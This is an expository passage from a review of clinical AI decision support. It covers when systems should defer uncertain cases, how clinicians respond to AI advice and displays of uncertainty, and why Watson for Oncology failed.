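Suppose a recommender gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a hospital has it defer the 200 most uncertain ones. If the uncertainty estimates are informative, those 200 might contain 60 of the errors. That leaves 40 errors in the 800 answered cases, so the error rate falls from 10% to 5%. If the estimates are uninformative, deferring those 200 cases is no better than deferring 200 at random. It removes about 20 errors and leaves about 80 in the 800 answered cases, so the error rate stays at about 10%.

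A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate on answered cases against coverage, which here means the share of cases answered, not how often a prediction set contains the right answer. As the system defers more cases, the error rate falls if the uncertainty is informative and stays flat if it isn't.

The curve leaves out the deferred patients, who still need a decision from somebody.

| Uncertainty estimates | Errors in 800 answered cases | Clinicians' error rate on 200 deferred cases | Errors in deferred cases | Total errors |
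|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 40 | 30% | 60 | 100 |
| Informative | 40 | 15% | 30 | 70 |
| Uninformative | 80 | 10% | 20 | 100 |

Deferral reduces total errors only if clinicians make fewer errors on the deferred cases than the recommender would have made. With informative uncertainty estimates, the recommender would have got 30% of those cases wrong, so deferral doesn't reduce errors if clinicians also get 30% wrong. A hospital can't assume that its clinicians' usual error rate will apply, because when the uncertainty estimates are good, the deferred cases are the hardest ones.

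### Chow's rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow published the standard rule for deciding when to defer. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a deferral, the system should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers and c set to 0.2. The system answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 80%, "no" if it is below 20%, and defers in between.

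The range shifts when one error is worse than the other. Suppose a missed cancer has a loss of 9, an unnecessary biopsy a loss of 1, and a specialist review a loss of 0.3, including the specialist's own mistakes. At a cancer risk of p, the expected loss is 1 − p with a biopsy and 9p without one. Both exceed 0.3 when p is between 3.3% and 70%, so the system should defer those cases.

Whether a case is worth deferring also depends on what the reviewer can add. Anna and Ben, from the earlier example, both had a 50% risk of relapse. A specialist would be wrong about Anna half the time, just as the model is, so her case isn't worth deferring. If a specialist could find out which of Ben's two models was right, the error rate would fall to 10%, and his case would be worth deferring if the review added a loss of less than 0.4. A system that defers based on total uncertainty would treat both patients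 the same way, because both have a 50% risk.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) covers numerical predictions and lets the cost of deferral vary from case to case. With squared-error loss, the expected loss from predicting the mean is the variance, so a case should be deferred when its variance exceeds the cost of deferral. If an assay costs a laboratory the equivalent of 0.5 squared pKd units, the laboratory should accept a prediction with a standard deviation of 0.4 (a variance of 0.16) and test the compound if the standard deviation is 1.

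Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are right. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work showing that the rule performs poorly when the probabilities contain large errors. With a c of 0.2, for example, the overconfident PROTAC model would have answered for the compounds it rated 94% likely to be active, and 35% of those answers would have been wrong.

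### The case for "I don't know"

In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) argue that medical models need a way to abstain when they are uncertain. Doctors faced with an unusual case ask a colleague, and a model that abstains can prompt them to seek a second opinion or collect more data. Four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no way to abstain.

Kompa and colleagues give the example of two patients with estimated risks of heart disease of 55% and 65%. When they refitted the model to 1,000 bootstrap samples, the standard deviations of the two risks were 7.6 and 15.3 percentage points. They suggest flagging the second patient as needing more information. However, if the threshold for treatment were 20%, a flag would almost certainly cause delay without changing the decision.

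They also say the software could still display the model's output when the model abstains. Abstaining is meant to alert a person to look at the case, not to hide the prediction.

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system of this kind, COMPOSER, which predicts sepsis 4 to 48 hours before doctors would suspect it. Before making a prediction, COMPOSER uses conformal prediction to compare the patient's data with stored examples from septic and non-septic patients. If the data are too unlike both, it labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no prediction.

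The COMPOSER study used the records of 515,720 patients from two US health systems. COMPOSER labelled about 8% of the time windows from septic patients and 20% of those from other patients as indeterminate. In intensive care at the second hospital, it produced 85% fewer false alarms than an ordinary neural network.

That reduction is hard to reconcile with the share of alarms that were correct, which rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%. If true alarms had stayed the same while false ones fell by 85%, the share would have risen to about 67%, so the two figures are probably based on different ways of counting alarms. COMPOSER also differed from the ordinary network in ways other than deferral, so deferral may explain only part of the improvement.

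COMPOSER has since been introduced at two emergency departments in San Diego, where it sends alerts to nurses. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 septic patients treated before its introduction with 1,152 treated in the five months after. In-hospital mortality after the introduction was 9.5%, while a statistical model predicted that it would have been 11.4% without COMPOSER.

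This is encouraging but weak evidence for deferral. Mortality before the change was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen. One of the two departments had no significant change. The study also compared COMPOSER with no COMPOSER, and an alert system that never deferred might have done as well.

### Predicting remission from psychosis

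van Opstal, Kia and colleagues (2024), in *Psychosis Prognosis Predictor*, let psychiatrists choose how cautious a model should be. They used trial data from 446 patients with a first episode of psychosis, all of whom started on the antipsychotic amisulpride. A neural network predicted whether each patient's symptoms would go into remission, and Monte Carlo dropout measured its uncertainty. The system then combined the probability and the uncertainty into one of seven categories, from "definite no-remission" through "unsure" to "definite remission".

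The study tested six versions of the task, which differed in how much follow-up data the model had and whether it predicted remission at week 4 or week 10. The table gives the median results.

| Level of caution | Predictions used | Accuracy | Patients without a model-based answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 61% | 0% |
| 1 | All except "unsure" | 67% | 10% |
| 2 | "Probable" and "definite" | 86% | 52% |
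| 3 | "Definite" only | 95% | 84% |

At level 2, the model is accurate enough to interest a psychiatrist but gives no answer for about half the patients. At level 3, it gives an answer for only about one in six.

The results for the deferred patients raise doubts about these figures. In the version that predicted week 10 from the first visit alone, accuracy was 52% for all patients and 73% for the 57% answered at level 2. That would mean the model was right for only about a quarter of the patients it deferred, whereas an uncertain model should be right for about half. The small sample may be to blame, since only 72 patients had week 10 data, or the accuracies at different levels may not be strictly comparable. Van Opstal and colleagues say the model still needs validation on outside data.

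The model also predicts how patients will do on a drug they are already taking. It doesn't compare drugs, so a psychiatrist can't use it to choose which one to prescribe.

### Choosing epilepsy drugs in Uganda

*Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studies deferral in treatment recommendation. Its system uses a language model to recommend drugs for children with epilepsy from the notes of Ugandan clinics. The system learns written guidance from the records of 50 patients, revises it in rounds, and keeps five versions. The model uses each version to suggest three drug regimens. The system's confidence in a regimen depends on how many versions produce it and how highly it ranks in each, much as in an ensemble.

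The table shows how often the top recommendation matched the doctor's prescription. The system learned only from Cohort A, so Cohort B tests whether it works on records from elsewhere.

| Cases answered | Agreement, Cohort A | Agreement, Cohort B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 75% |
| Most confident half | 90% | 95% |
| Most confident quarter | 96% | 99% |

The confidence scores are clearly informative. In the less confident half, agreement was only about 50% in Cohort A and 55% in Cohort B.

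Some of the difference probably reflects how complicated the prescriptions were. At first visits in Cohort A, one of the system's three suggestions matched the prescription in 90% of single-drug cases but only 31% of combination cases. If most of the confident cases involved a single drug, a clinic could find many of them without a confidence score.

As with other recommenders trained on prescriptions, the system's agreement with a doctor doesn't show that the drug worked. Rajesh and colleagues also chose their confidence thresholds after the fact. They write in the abstract that the system can "auto-handle" the confident half of cases, but in their statement on responsible use they require a clinician to oversee every recommendation.

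### Deferral in breast screening

The largest test of deferral in routine care comes from diagnosis. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. The software labels a mammogram "normal" when it predicts with high confidence that there is no cancer. When it predicts with high confidence that a mammogram is suspicious, it shows a warning to a radiologist who has judged it clear. It makes no prediction when its confidence is too low for either label, as in about 39% of the examinations read with its help.

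After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and they recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. The study was not randomised, and radiologists chose when to use the software, sometimes after seeing its "normal" label.

The software's warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses, but these came from confident predictions, so the extra cancers detected are not evidence that deferral works. Deferral could help mainly by saving time, since radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms labelled normal and 67 seconds on the others.

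Radiologists still read all the mammograms, and they found 20 cancers among the 154,891 labelled normal. That is about one in 7,700, but it excludes any cancers the radiologists also missed. Eisemann and colleagues need two to three more years of follow-up to count those.

A later trial went further and excluded low-risk mammograms from human reading. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. Cancer detection rose by 15%, but so did the number of women recalled.

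The randomised trial MASAI included more than 100,000 Swedish women. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, one radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones. AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, reports that the rate of cancers appearing between screenings was no worse than with standard double reading. But the AI software sorted mammograms by cancer risk, not by its own uncertainty, and a radiologist read every one.

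### Confident errors stay in the system

A system that defers only uncertain cases will never pass on an error it makes confidently. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) found that deferring uncertain cases can make a model's remaining predictions worse. They tested models that used intensive-care records, chest X-rays or both to identify 25 conditions. Their main combined model had an average C statistic of 0.739 when it answered every case, but 0.705 when averaged over different rates of deferral. It often assigned low confidence to correct predictions and high confidence to wrong ones, particularly for conditions that were rare in the data.

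Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a rare condition. A model gives 20 of them a probability near 50% and the other 30 a probability below 10%, because it has seen few such cases. The hospital defers every patient with a probability between 20% and 80%, which includes the 20 patients and 180 healthy people. If the model correctly clears everyone else, it makes 30 errors in 800 answers, or under 4%. Yet it misses every patient with the condition whom the hospital didn't defer.

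Temperature scaling, which keeps the predictions in the same order, left the figure at 0.705. Giving more weight to rare conditions during training raised it to 0.764 but more than doubled the overall expected calibration error. A hospital that chose between the models on overall calibration error alone would have picked the model that deferred less well.

*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* shows that good accuracy can hide confident errors. On one set of images of the digestive tract, accuracy rose from 68% to 85% when the model deferred all but the quarter of cases it was most confident about. But it still missed 39% of the abnormal images in that quarter. The reported figures also imply that about 18% of the images it confidently called normal were abnormal, although the paper concludes that deferral reliably picks out normal cases.

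Language models may be confidently wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) compared physicians and language models as graders of answers to clinical questions. Physicians abstained more often as the questions got harder, but the models did not consistently do so. The paper points out that a definite but wrong grade gives no signal that a physician should review it.

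### Who gets deferred

A system can also defer more often for some groups of patients than for others. Suppose it defers for 15% of patients in a group that makes up 90% of the total, and for 65% of patients in the group that makes up the rest. The overall deferral rate is 20%, which might look reasonable to a hospital that didn't check the groups separately.

This could happen with the model of emergency care after chemotherapy described earlier, whose predictions were less certain for Black patients. A single uncertainty threshold would probably defer more of their cases. That might help them if a specialist reviewed the cases promptly, but it would harm them if they waited in a long queue while other patients got an immediate answer. Setting a separate threshold for each group would equalise the deferral rates, but the system would then answer more cases in the group where it is least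 reliable.

*Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* tested models that outline liver tumours on scans. When one model deferred the least confident 30% of cases, two-thirds of the deferred tumours were smaller than 5 millilitres, so the burden fell mainly on patients with small tumours. Deferral raised the overlap between the model's outlines and the correct ones from 0.37 to 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect. More than half of that gain came from removing 22 scans on which the model had found no tumour, and a hospital could remove those scans without using an uncertainty estimate.

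### When nobody can take the case

The strongest practical objection to deferral is that it needs a fallback. In the example at the start of this section, clinicians had to review 200 cases to catch the 60 the system would have got wrong. If they don't have time, patients wait, which is especially dangerous in sepsis. *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* warns that a system that abstains too readily could withhold sound recommendations and delay care.

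Suppose specialists with a 15% error rate can review only 50 of the 200 deferred cases. Less experienced staff handle the other 150 without any recommendation and get 40% of them wrong. The total is then 40 + 7.5 + 60, or about 108 errors, which is more than the 100 the recommender would have made alone. If the staff instead followed the recommender, which is wrong in 30% of those 150 cases, the total would be about 93.

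When no better fallback exists, the system should show its recommendation with a clear warning, as Kompa and colleagues allow, instead of leaving the screen blank. For example, the epilepsy system is meant to help clinics that have few specialists, but if it deferred half of the cases, those specialists would have to review that half. A clinic could adjust the confidence threshold to match the number of cases it can review, but a lower threshold means accepting more errors.

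Staff also need to know what to do when the system withholds a recommendation. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how users should treat an indeterminate case differently from one with a low risk of sepsis. If nurses see no alarm in either case, they may assume that an indeterminate patient is safe. The researchers suggest dividing indeterminate cases by cause, so that missing data, for example, could prompt a request for more laboratory tests.

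Better evaluations would help hospitals judge whether a system defers the right cases. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) tests whether language models answer, request more information or pass the case to a clinician. Its cases are synthetic, and the researchers could not count any deferral as correct because no clinically validated standard exists for when to defer.

Drug-discovery laboratories rarely lack a fallback, because a compound that the model is unsure about can wait for an assay.

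## What clinicians do with a recommendation and its uncertainty

Reporting uncertainty helps only if clinicians respond to it sensibly. They may accept a computer's wrong advice despite evidence against it, which is called automation bias, or ignore correct advice, which is often called algorithm aversion. A good display of uncertainty should reduce both errors by leading clinicians to rely on advice according to how likely it is to be right.

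### Wrong advice about antidepressants

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw five cases without a recommendation, eight with a good one and four with a bad one. Five experts had rated the drugs for each patient as 0 (worst choice), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best).

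The clinicians' choices scored 0.357 on average without advice, 0.384 with good advice and 0.299 with bad advice. The drop with bad advice was statistically significant, but the gain with good advice was not. The average over all cases with advice was 0.356, so the recommender made almost no difference overall.

The clinicians lost far more by ignoring good recommendations than by accepting bad ones (automation bias), because following every good recommendation would have scored 1 on those cases. But the experts' ratings were themselves opinions, and experienced psychiatrists scored only 0.357, so some of the gap may be reasonable disagreement about which drug is best.

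The clinicians saw numbers next to the advice, including the predicted chance that the patient would stay on the drug for at least three months. For the top drug, this chance was always between 0.70 and 0.80, whether the advice was good or bad, so clinicians couldn't use it to spot bad advice. Explanations didn't help either. When bad advice came with four supposedly supporting details from the patient's history, the average score fell to 0.262.

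### Following advice too often and too rarely

Later experiments found both mistakes, and some found much stronger automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Accuracy fell from 79.7% with correct suggestions to 19.8% with wrong ones among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

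In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the software was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. Their confidence was unrelated to whether the software was right. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) found that physicians making treatment decisions struggled to learn from patients' results when these contradicted an AI system's classifications. The physicians had little other information about the patients and weren't told whether the system had been validated. A review of such research, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, concludes that clinicians often can't reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

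*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured how often the same 46 physicians rejected good advice from a language model and accepted bad advice. They rejected the model's answer in 35.7% of cases where they were wrong and it was right, and accepted its answer in 35.4% of cases where they were right and it was wrong. Their accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model's help.

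We can use these two rates to work out what a display of uncertainty needs to achieve. Suppose a physician and a model disagree in 100 cases, and the model is right in 70 and the physician in 30. Only the rates in the first row of the table come from the study.

| Physician's behaviour | Good advice accepted | Bad advice resisted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the study | 64% | 65% | 64 |
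| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 70 |
| More sceptical of all advice | 50% | 80% | 59 |
| Better at telling good from bad | 80% | 80% | 80 |

A warning that makes physicians more sceptical of all advice would reduce automation bias but lead to more mistakes overall, so the uncertainty shown with a recommendation has to help them tell good advice from bad.

In the same study, physicians were more likely to follow the model's advice when it came with a supporting citation, whether the advice was good or bad. They adopted 77% of good advice with a citation, compared with 34% without one, but resisted only 35% of bad advice with a citation, compared with 92% without one. They seem to have treated a citation as a sign of reliability even when the answer was wrong. At these rates, citations improve decisions only if the model is right in more than 57% of the disagreements. The comparison depends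 on physicians' ratings of which answers had support, so answers with citations may also have differed in other ways.

Ignoring an accurate model's advice can lead to wrong diagnoses. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI system's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the system's answer in 395 of these, and 96% of those final diagnoses were correct. They rejected it in the other 104, and only 32% of those final diagnoses were correct. The system may also have been wrong in some of the 71 cases that clinicians misdiagnosed after rejecting its answer, but the clinicians weren't good at choosing when to overrule it.

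*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a language model in ordinary practice in Kenya. The model reviewed clinicians' notes and issued a red alert when it detected a potentially serious problem. Experts judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of 1,000 red alerts. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the experts considered 716 of these decisions unjustified.

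There is also evidence that doctors don't simply copy AI advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared specialists' notes with and without the chatbot's help, and a classifier could barely tell them apart. Diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. These results are reassuring about automation bias, but they would look the same if the specialists had paid the chatbot little attention.

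### Hiding the unreliable recommendations

The deferral calculations in the previous section assumed that clinicians treat a deferred case as they would without the software. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 US clinicians who treat acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians estimated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, then chose treatments.

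Every clinician began with three cases without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the model's predictions and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of its unreliable predictions. The table covers only the unreliable predictions, which were right about 10% of the time.

| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | False diagnoses | Missed diagnoses |
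|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 27% | 39% |
| Wrong predictions | 56% | 43% | 44% |
| Deferral message | 64% | 21% | 46% |

Hiding the wrong predictions restored most of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who saw the deferral message made fewer false diagnoses and missed more conditions than they had without AI. If half the conditions were present, clinicians would make about three fewer false diagnoses and miss three or four more conditions per 100 judgements, which is worse overall when a missed diagnosis does more harm than a false one. The rise in missed diagnoses was not statistically significant, but the 35% relative rise in missed treatments was.

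Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message to mean that the condition was absent, even though everyone in that group had to pass a comprehension check. A similar worry is that nurses might treat a patient as safe when the COMPOSER sepsis system issues no alarm.

The comparison with "no AI" is weaker because those cases always came first, and clinicians may have changed their approach as they went on. The comparison between the two randomised groups is more reliable. In that comparison, hiding the predictions halved false diagnoses, while missed diagnoses were about equally common. However, the researchers chose in advance which predictions to hide, knowing which were usually wrong. A real system has to rely on its own uncertainty estimates and would probably be less accurate at hiding wrong predictions.

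### Showing pharmacists a histogram

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester et al., 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of showing uncertainty. Thirty US pharmacists checked photographs of filled pill bottles against reference images. Half received only the AI's advice on whether the pills matched. The other half also saw a histogram of the model's predicted probabilities, generated by Monte Carlo dropout with 50 predictions per image.

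Each pharmacist made 100 decisions with AI help. The researchers lowered the system's accuracy from 98% to 79% so that the pharmacists would see enough errors.

| Contents of the bottle | AI advice | Decisions per group | Correct with plain advice | Correct with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug | Reject | 330 | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug | Approve | 30 | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug | Approve | 900 | 99.2% | 94.1% |
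| Right drug | Reject | 240 | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Lester and colleagues emphasise that the histogram protected pharmacists from advice to approve the wrong drug, but that result comes from only 30 decisions in each group, and the difference between 76.7% and 83.3% is two decisions. Overall accuracy was slightly lower with the histogram, at 93.1% compared with 94.2%.

The overall figure gives all mistakes equal weight. Pharmacists with the histogram let 18 wrong drugs through and rejected 86 correct ones, compared with 34 and 52 for the other group. The histogram was therefore better in this experiment if dispensing a wrong drug is more than about twice as bad as rejecting a correct one, which it surely is.

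Real pharmacies make far fewer errors than the 24% in the experiment. Lester and colleagues cite a dispensing error rate of 1.5%. If that share of bottles held the wrong drug, the same error rates would mean about 44 extra rejections for each additional wrong drug caught. A pharmacy might still accept that, because a second look is quick and the wrong drug can kill a patient.

The evidence is weak because each group had only 15 pharmacists and the groups differed in average age (about 36 and 43). Most of the extra rejections were in cases where the AI correctly approved the drug, and one or two unusually cautious pharmacists could have made many of them.

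### Traffic lights for a language model's advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. Both groups worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors inserted deliberately. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, a numerical rating of each recommendation, and a red, yellow or green light. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

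This is the most encouraging result for displaying uncertainty to physicians. However, the group saw all the cues together, so any one of them could be responsible. The overall score also doesn't show whether the cues helped physicians reject bad advice, accept good advice or just think more carefully.

According to the trial's entry on Veeva, a database of clinical trials, the light came from the confidence ratings of three language models. This works like an ensemble and has the same weakness, because an error that all three models share could get a green light. One of the three was GPT-5.1, from the same family as the model that gave the advice.

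Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco plan to test intervals separately in *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study that had not begun recruiting in May 2026. About 100 clinicians will each assess eight invented patients with chest pain or breathlessness. Some predictions will have 95% intervals and others won't, and half the predictions will be deliberately misleading. Wide intervals on the misleading predictions would be a useful warning, but narrow ones might make clinicians trust a wrong answer more.

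### Prediction sets in human hands

Two experiments from 2024 gave people prediction sets to help with non-medical tasks. Cresswell and colleagues found that people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage. Zhang and colleagues found that conformal sets were no better than the model's top answer or top few answers for labelling easy images, but had some advantage for images unlike the training data, particularly when the sets were small.

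Later work gives reasons for caution about prediction sets in medicine. Hullman and colleagues argue that theory doesn't establish how best to use one. Suppose a 90% set contains pneumonia and heart failure, but the doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung. The doctor could choose the likelier diagnosis in the set, order another test or stick with the original suspicion. The set doesn't show how likely each diagnosis is, and the 90% is an average over patients, so the doctor can't easily combine the set with what they know about this patient.

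*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes a randomised experiment in which 101 US radiologists each reviewed 20 cases with a language model's help. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice. Such a list has no guaranteed coverage, so the experiment doesn't directly test prediction sets, but it undermines the assumption that showing alternatives automatically makes doctors more careful.

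Clinicians may like a display that doesn't improve their decisions. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025), they rated conformal intervals as clear, trustworthy and useful. One respondent, who did not prescribe drugs, thought the display could help decide whether to order a urine test, a decision where uncertainty should matter. These opinions don't show whether the display improves decisions.

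### The format of the display

Most tools in use show much less about uncertainty than these experiments did. *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Gray, Page and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 130 systems. The most common way of expressing uncertainty was a plain probability such as "risk = 70%", which 68 systems used. Only a few gave an interval around it. One system could output "unsure", and it was the only one whose developers had tested how its stated uncertainty affected decisions.

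A plain probability can be ambiguous. Gray and colleagues describe a sleep apnoea tool that estimated a patient's risk at 31%. This could mean that 31% of similar patients have the condition, that the patient has it on 31% of nights, or that it affects 31% of the patient's time asleep. "Out of 100 people like you, 31 have sleep apnoea" would remove the ambiguity but not show how reliable the estimate is.

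Effective sample size is a way of showing that reliability as a number of patients. If a model predicts a risk p and the variance of that prediction is v, the effective sample size is

n = p(1 − p) / v.

For a risk of 30%, n is 10 if the standard error is 14.5 percentage points and about 10,000 if it is 0.46 points. In the first case, a doctor could tell the patient that the estimate is about as reliable as one from 10 patients like them. Most people would find that easier to understand than a variance, but it isn't clear that it leads to better decisions than an interval does. Like a bootstrap interval, n leaves out errors in the model's design.

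van Daalen, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology*, prefer traffic lights to numerical scores. They worry that doctors would treat one value of an uncertainty score as a "magic cutoff", as some do with a fixed reading on cancer scans that is supposed to separate benign from malignant tumours. But a traffic light has cutoffs too, and hides how close a patient is to them. Van Daalen and colleagues recommend setting the cutoffs separately for each model and clinic.

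Colours can also mean different things in different tools. In one system that Gray and colleagues reviewed, red means above-average risk, while in another, a greener display means a smaller likely error. The red alerts in Kenya indicated a serious problem, not an unreliable recommendation. A patient who is almost certain to need surgery could therefore be red for risk and green for certainty. A hospital that uses several tools would need to make the colours consistent.

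### Telling patients

Riley and colleagues asked patient groups whether doctors should share the uncertainty in a predicted risk. Members generally wanted to know about it so that they could weigh their options. A member of a group representing people with Ewing sarcoma, a rare cancer, recalled a consultant saying that a patient had a 70% chance of survival, and now wondered how reliable that figure was. The member thought that knowing the interval around it might have changed the treatment and would have let the family weigh the treatment's benefits against its side effects.

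The same person accepted that some patients would not want this information, particularly if only one treatment was available. People who join such groups may also want more detail than most patients do, and wanting the information doesn't mean they would make better decisions with it.

According to Riley and colleagues, the risk-prediction specialists Kattan and Gerds oppose presenting this extra uncertainty. They argue that a risk already expresses uncertainty, so an interval around it may complicate the conversation for no benefit. This is the argument that a forced choice needs only the best estimate, applied to patients, and it is strongest when the patient has nothing left to decide or find out.

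It is weaker when the patient could seek a second opinion, have another test or choose a milder treatment. Patients have more reason to do so when a survival estimate is based on 10 patients than when it is based on 10,000. The doctor could give the interval as a number of people, as in an example from Riley and colleagues: among 100 people with the same estimated risk, between about 78 and 100 will have a recurrence of breast cancer within five years.

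The International Patient Decision Aids Standards collaboration publishes guidance on decision aids, the leaflets and websites that help patients choose a treatment. It warns that uncertainty around a risk can be upsetting and hard to understand, and that nobody has yet determined the best way to communicate it. An earlier review by Politi and colleagues concluded that reactions to uncertainty may depend on the person and on how the doctor presents it.

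Riley and colleagues want an interval to be available when a patient asks how sure the doctor is, though they don't want doctors to show one to every patient. Having it available seems right, because a doctor whose software shows only "70%" can't answer that question.

### Effects on patients' health

Better decisions about invented patients may not make real patients healthier. In the Kenyan trial, Agweyu and colleagues compared 52 clinicians who had the language model's help with 51 who did not. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the model's help and 2.0% of the other patients. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Experts did rate the assisted clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans more highly.

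That trial tested the advice as a whole, and it remains unclear whether any display of uncertainty has improved patients' outcomes. Finding out could take a very large study. The Kenyan trial included more than 9,000 patients, but simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in rare events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, would take more than 100,000. A trial that gave both groups the same advice but showed its uncertainty to only one group would probably need even more, because the difference in outcomes would likely be smaller.

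## Failures of deployed systems and what regulators require

Experiments with invented patients can't show how often leaving out uncertainty causes problems in real hospitals. Two widely sold systems, IBM's Watson for Oncology and the Epic sepsis model, drew heavy criticism after hospitals started using them. Calibrated uncertainty estimates might have flagged their bad outputs, or the fault might have been in the training data, the testing or how hospitals used them.

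### Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology recommended treatments for individual cancer patients. IBM agreed in 2012 to train it with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, and by 2018 about 230 hospitals were using it.

Watson for Oncology showed doctors more than one answer. *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*, which tested a later version in China, describes three colours: green for a recommended treatment with strong evidence, amber for a treatment to consider, and red for one to avoid. Watson gave no recommendation for types of case it didn't support, which was a simple form of deferral. However, the colours were not validated probabilities that a recommendation was right.

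STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) described slides an IBM executive presented to colleagues in 2017. In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy and the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries a prominent warning that it can cause fatal bleeding and that doctors shouldn't give it to patients with serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this example came from system testing, not a real patient's care. The slides did not mention any patient being harmed.

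According to the slides, the problems came largely from how Watson was trained. Doctors and engineers had made up the training cases, and for each type of cancer, one or two doctors had taught Watson what to recommend. There were 635 cases for lung cancer and only 106 for ovarian cancer. Memorial Sloan Kettering defended the invented cases, saying that old patient records reflect outdated standards of care.

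A good estimate of model uncertainty might have caught some errors, because a sample of 106 cases can miss an uncommon complication. If a complication affects 1 patient in 100, there is about a one-in-three chance that 106 randomly drawn cases include no one with it. A model that flagged patients unlike its training cases could have deferred to a clinician.

But uncertainty estimates would not have exposed the doctors' preferences. Like HADRec, a system trained on doctors' choices can be well calibrated about what they would prescribe, even if they choose badly. To find the problem, IBM had to compare the recommendations with guidelines, other specialists' choices or patients' results. A simple check against the drug's label would have blocked the recommendation for the bleeding patient, without any statistics.

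IBM's testing was also weak. Its published studies measured how often Watson agreed with oncologists, and according to STAT, one presentation described them as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". The systematic review *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* found 26 studies of Watson, in which its agreement with hospitals' cancer teams ranged from 23% to 96%. Agreement was generally lower for older patients, for advanced cancers and in places where the recommended treatments were hard to get. Some disagreement may therefore reflect the treatments a hospital could supply, which no estimate of the model's uncertainty would capture.

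The main faults were in the training data and validation. IBM told STAT that it had released 11 updates in a year and added national treatment guidelines. IBM sold much of its health business in 2022.

Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) advised hospitals to have suppliers prove that a system works on the hospital's own data before committing to it. Many hospitals adopted the Epic sepsis model without requiring this proof.

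### The first Epic sepsis model

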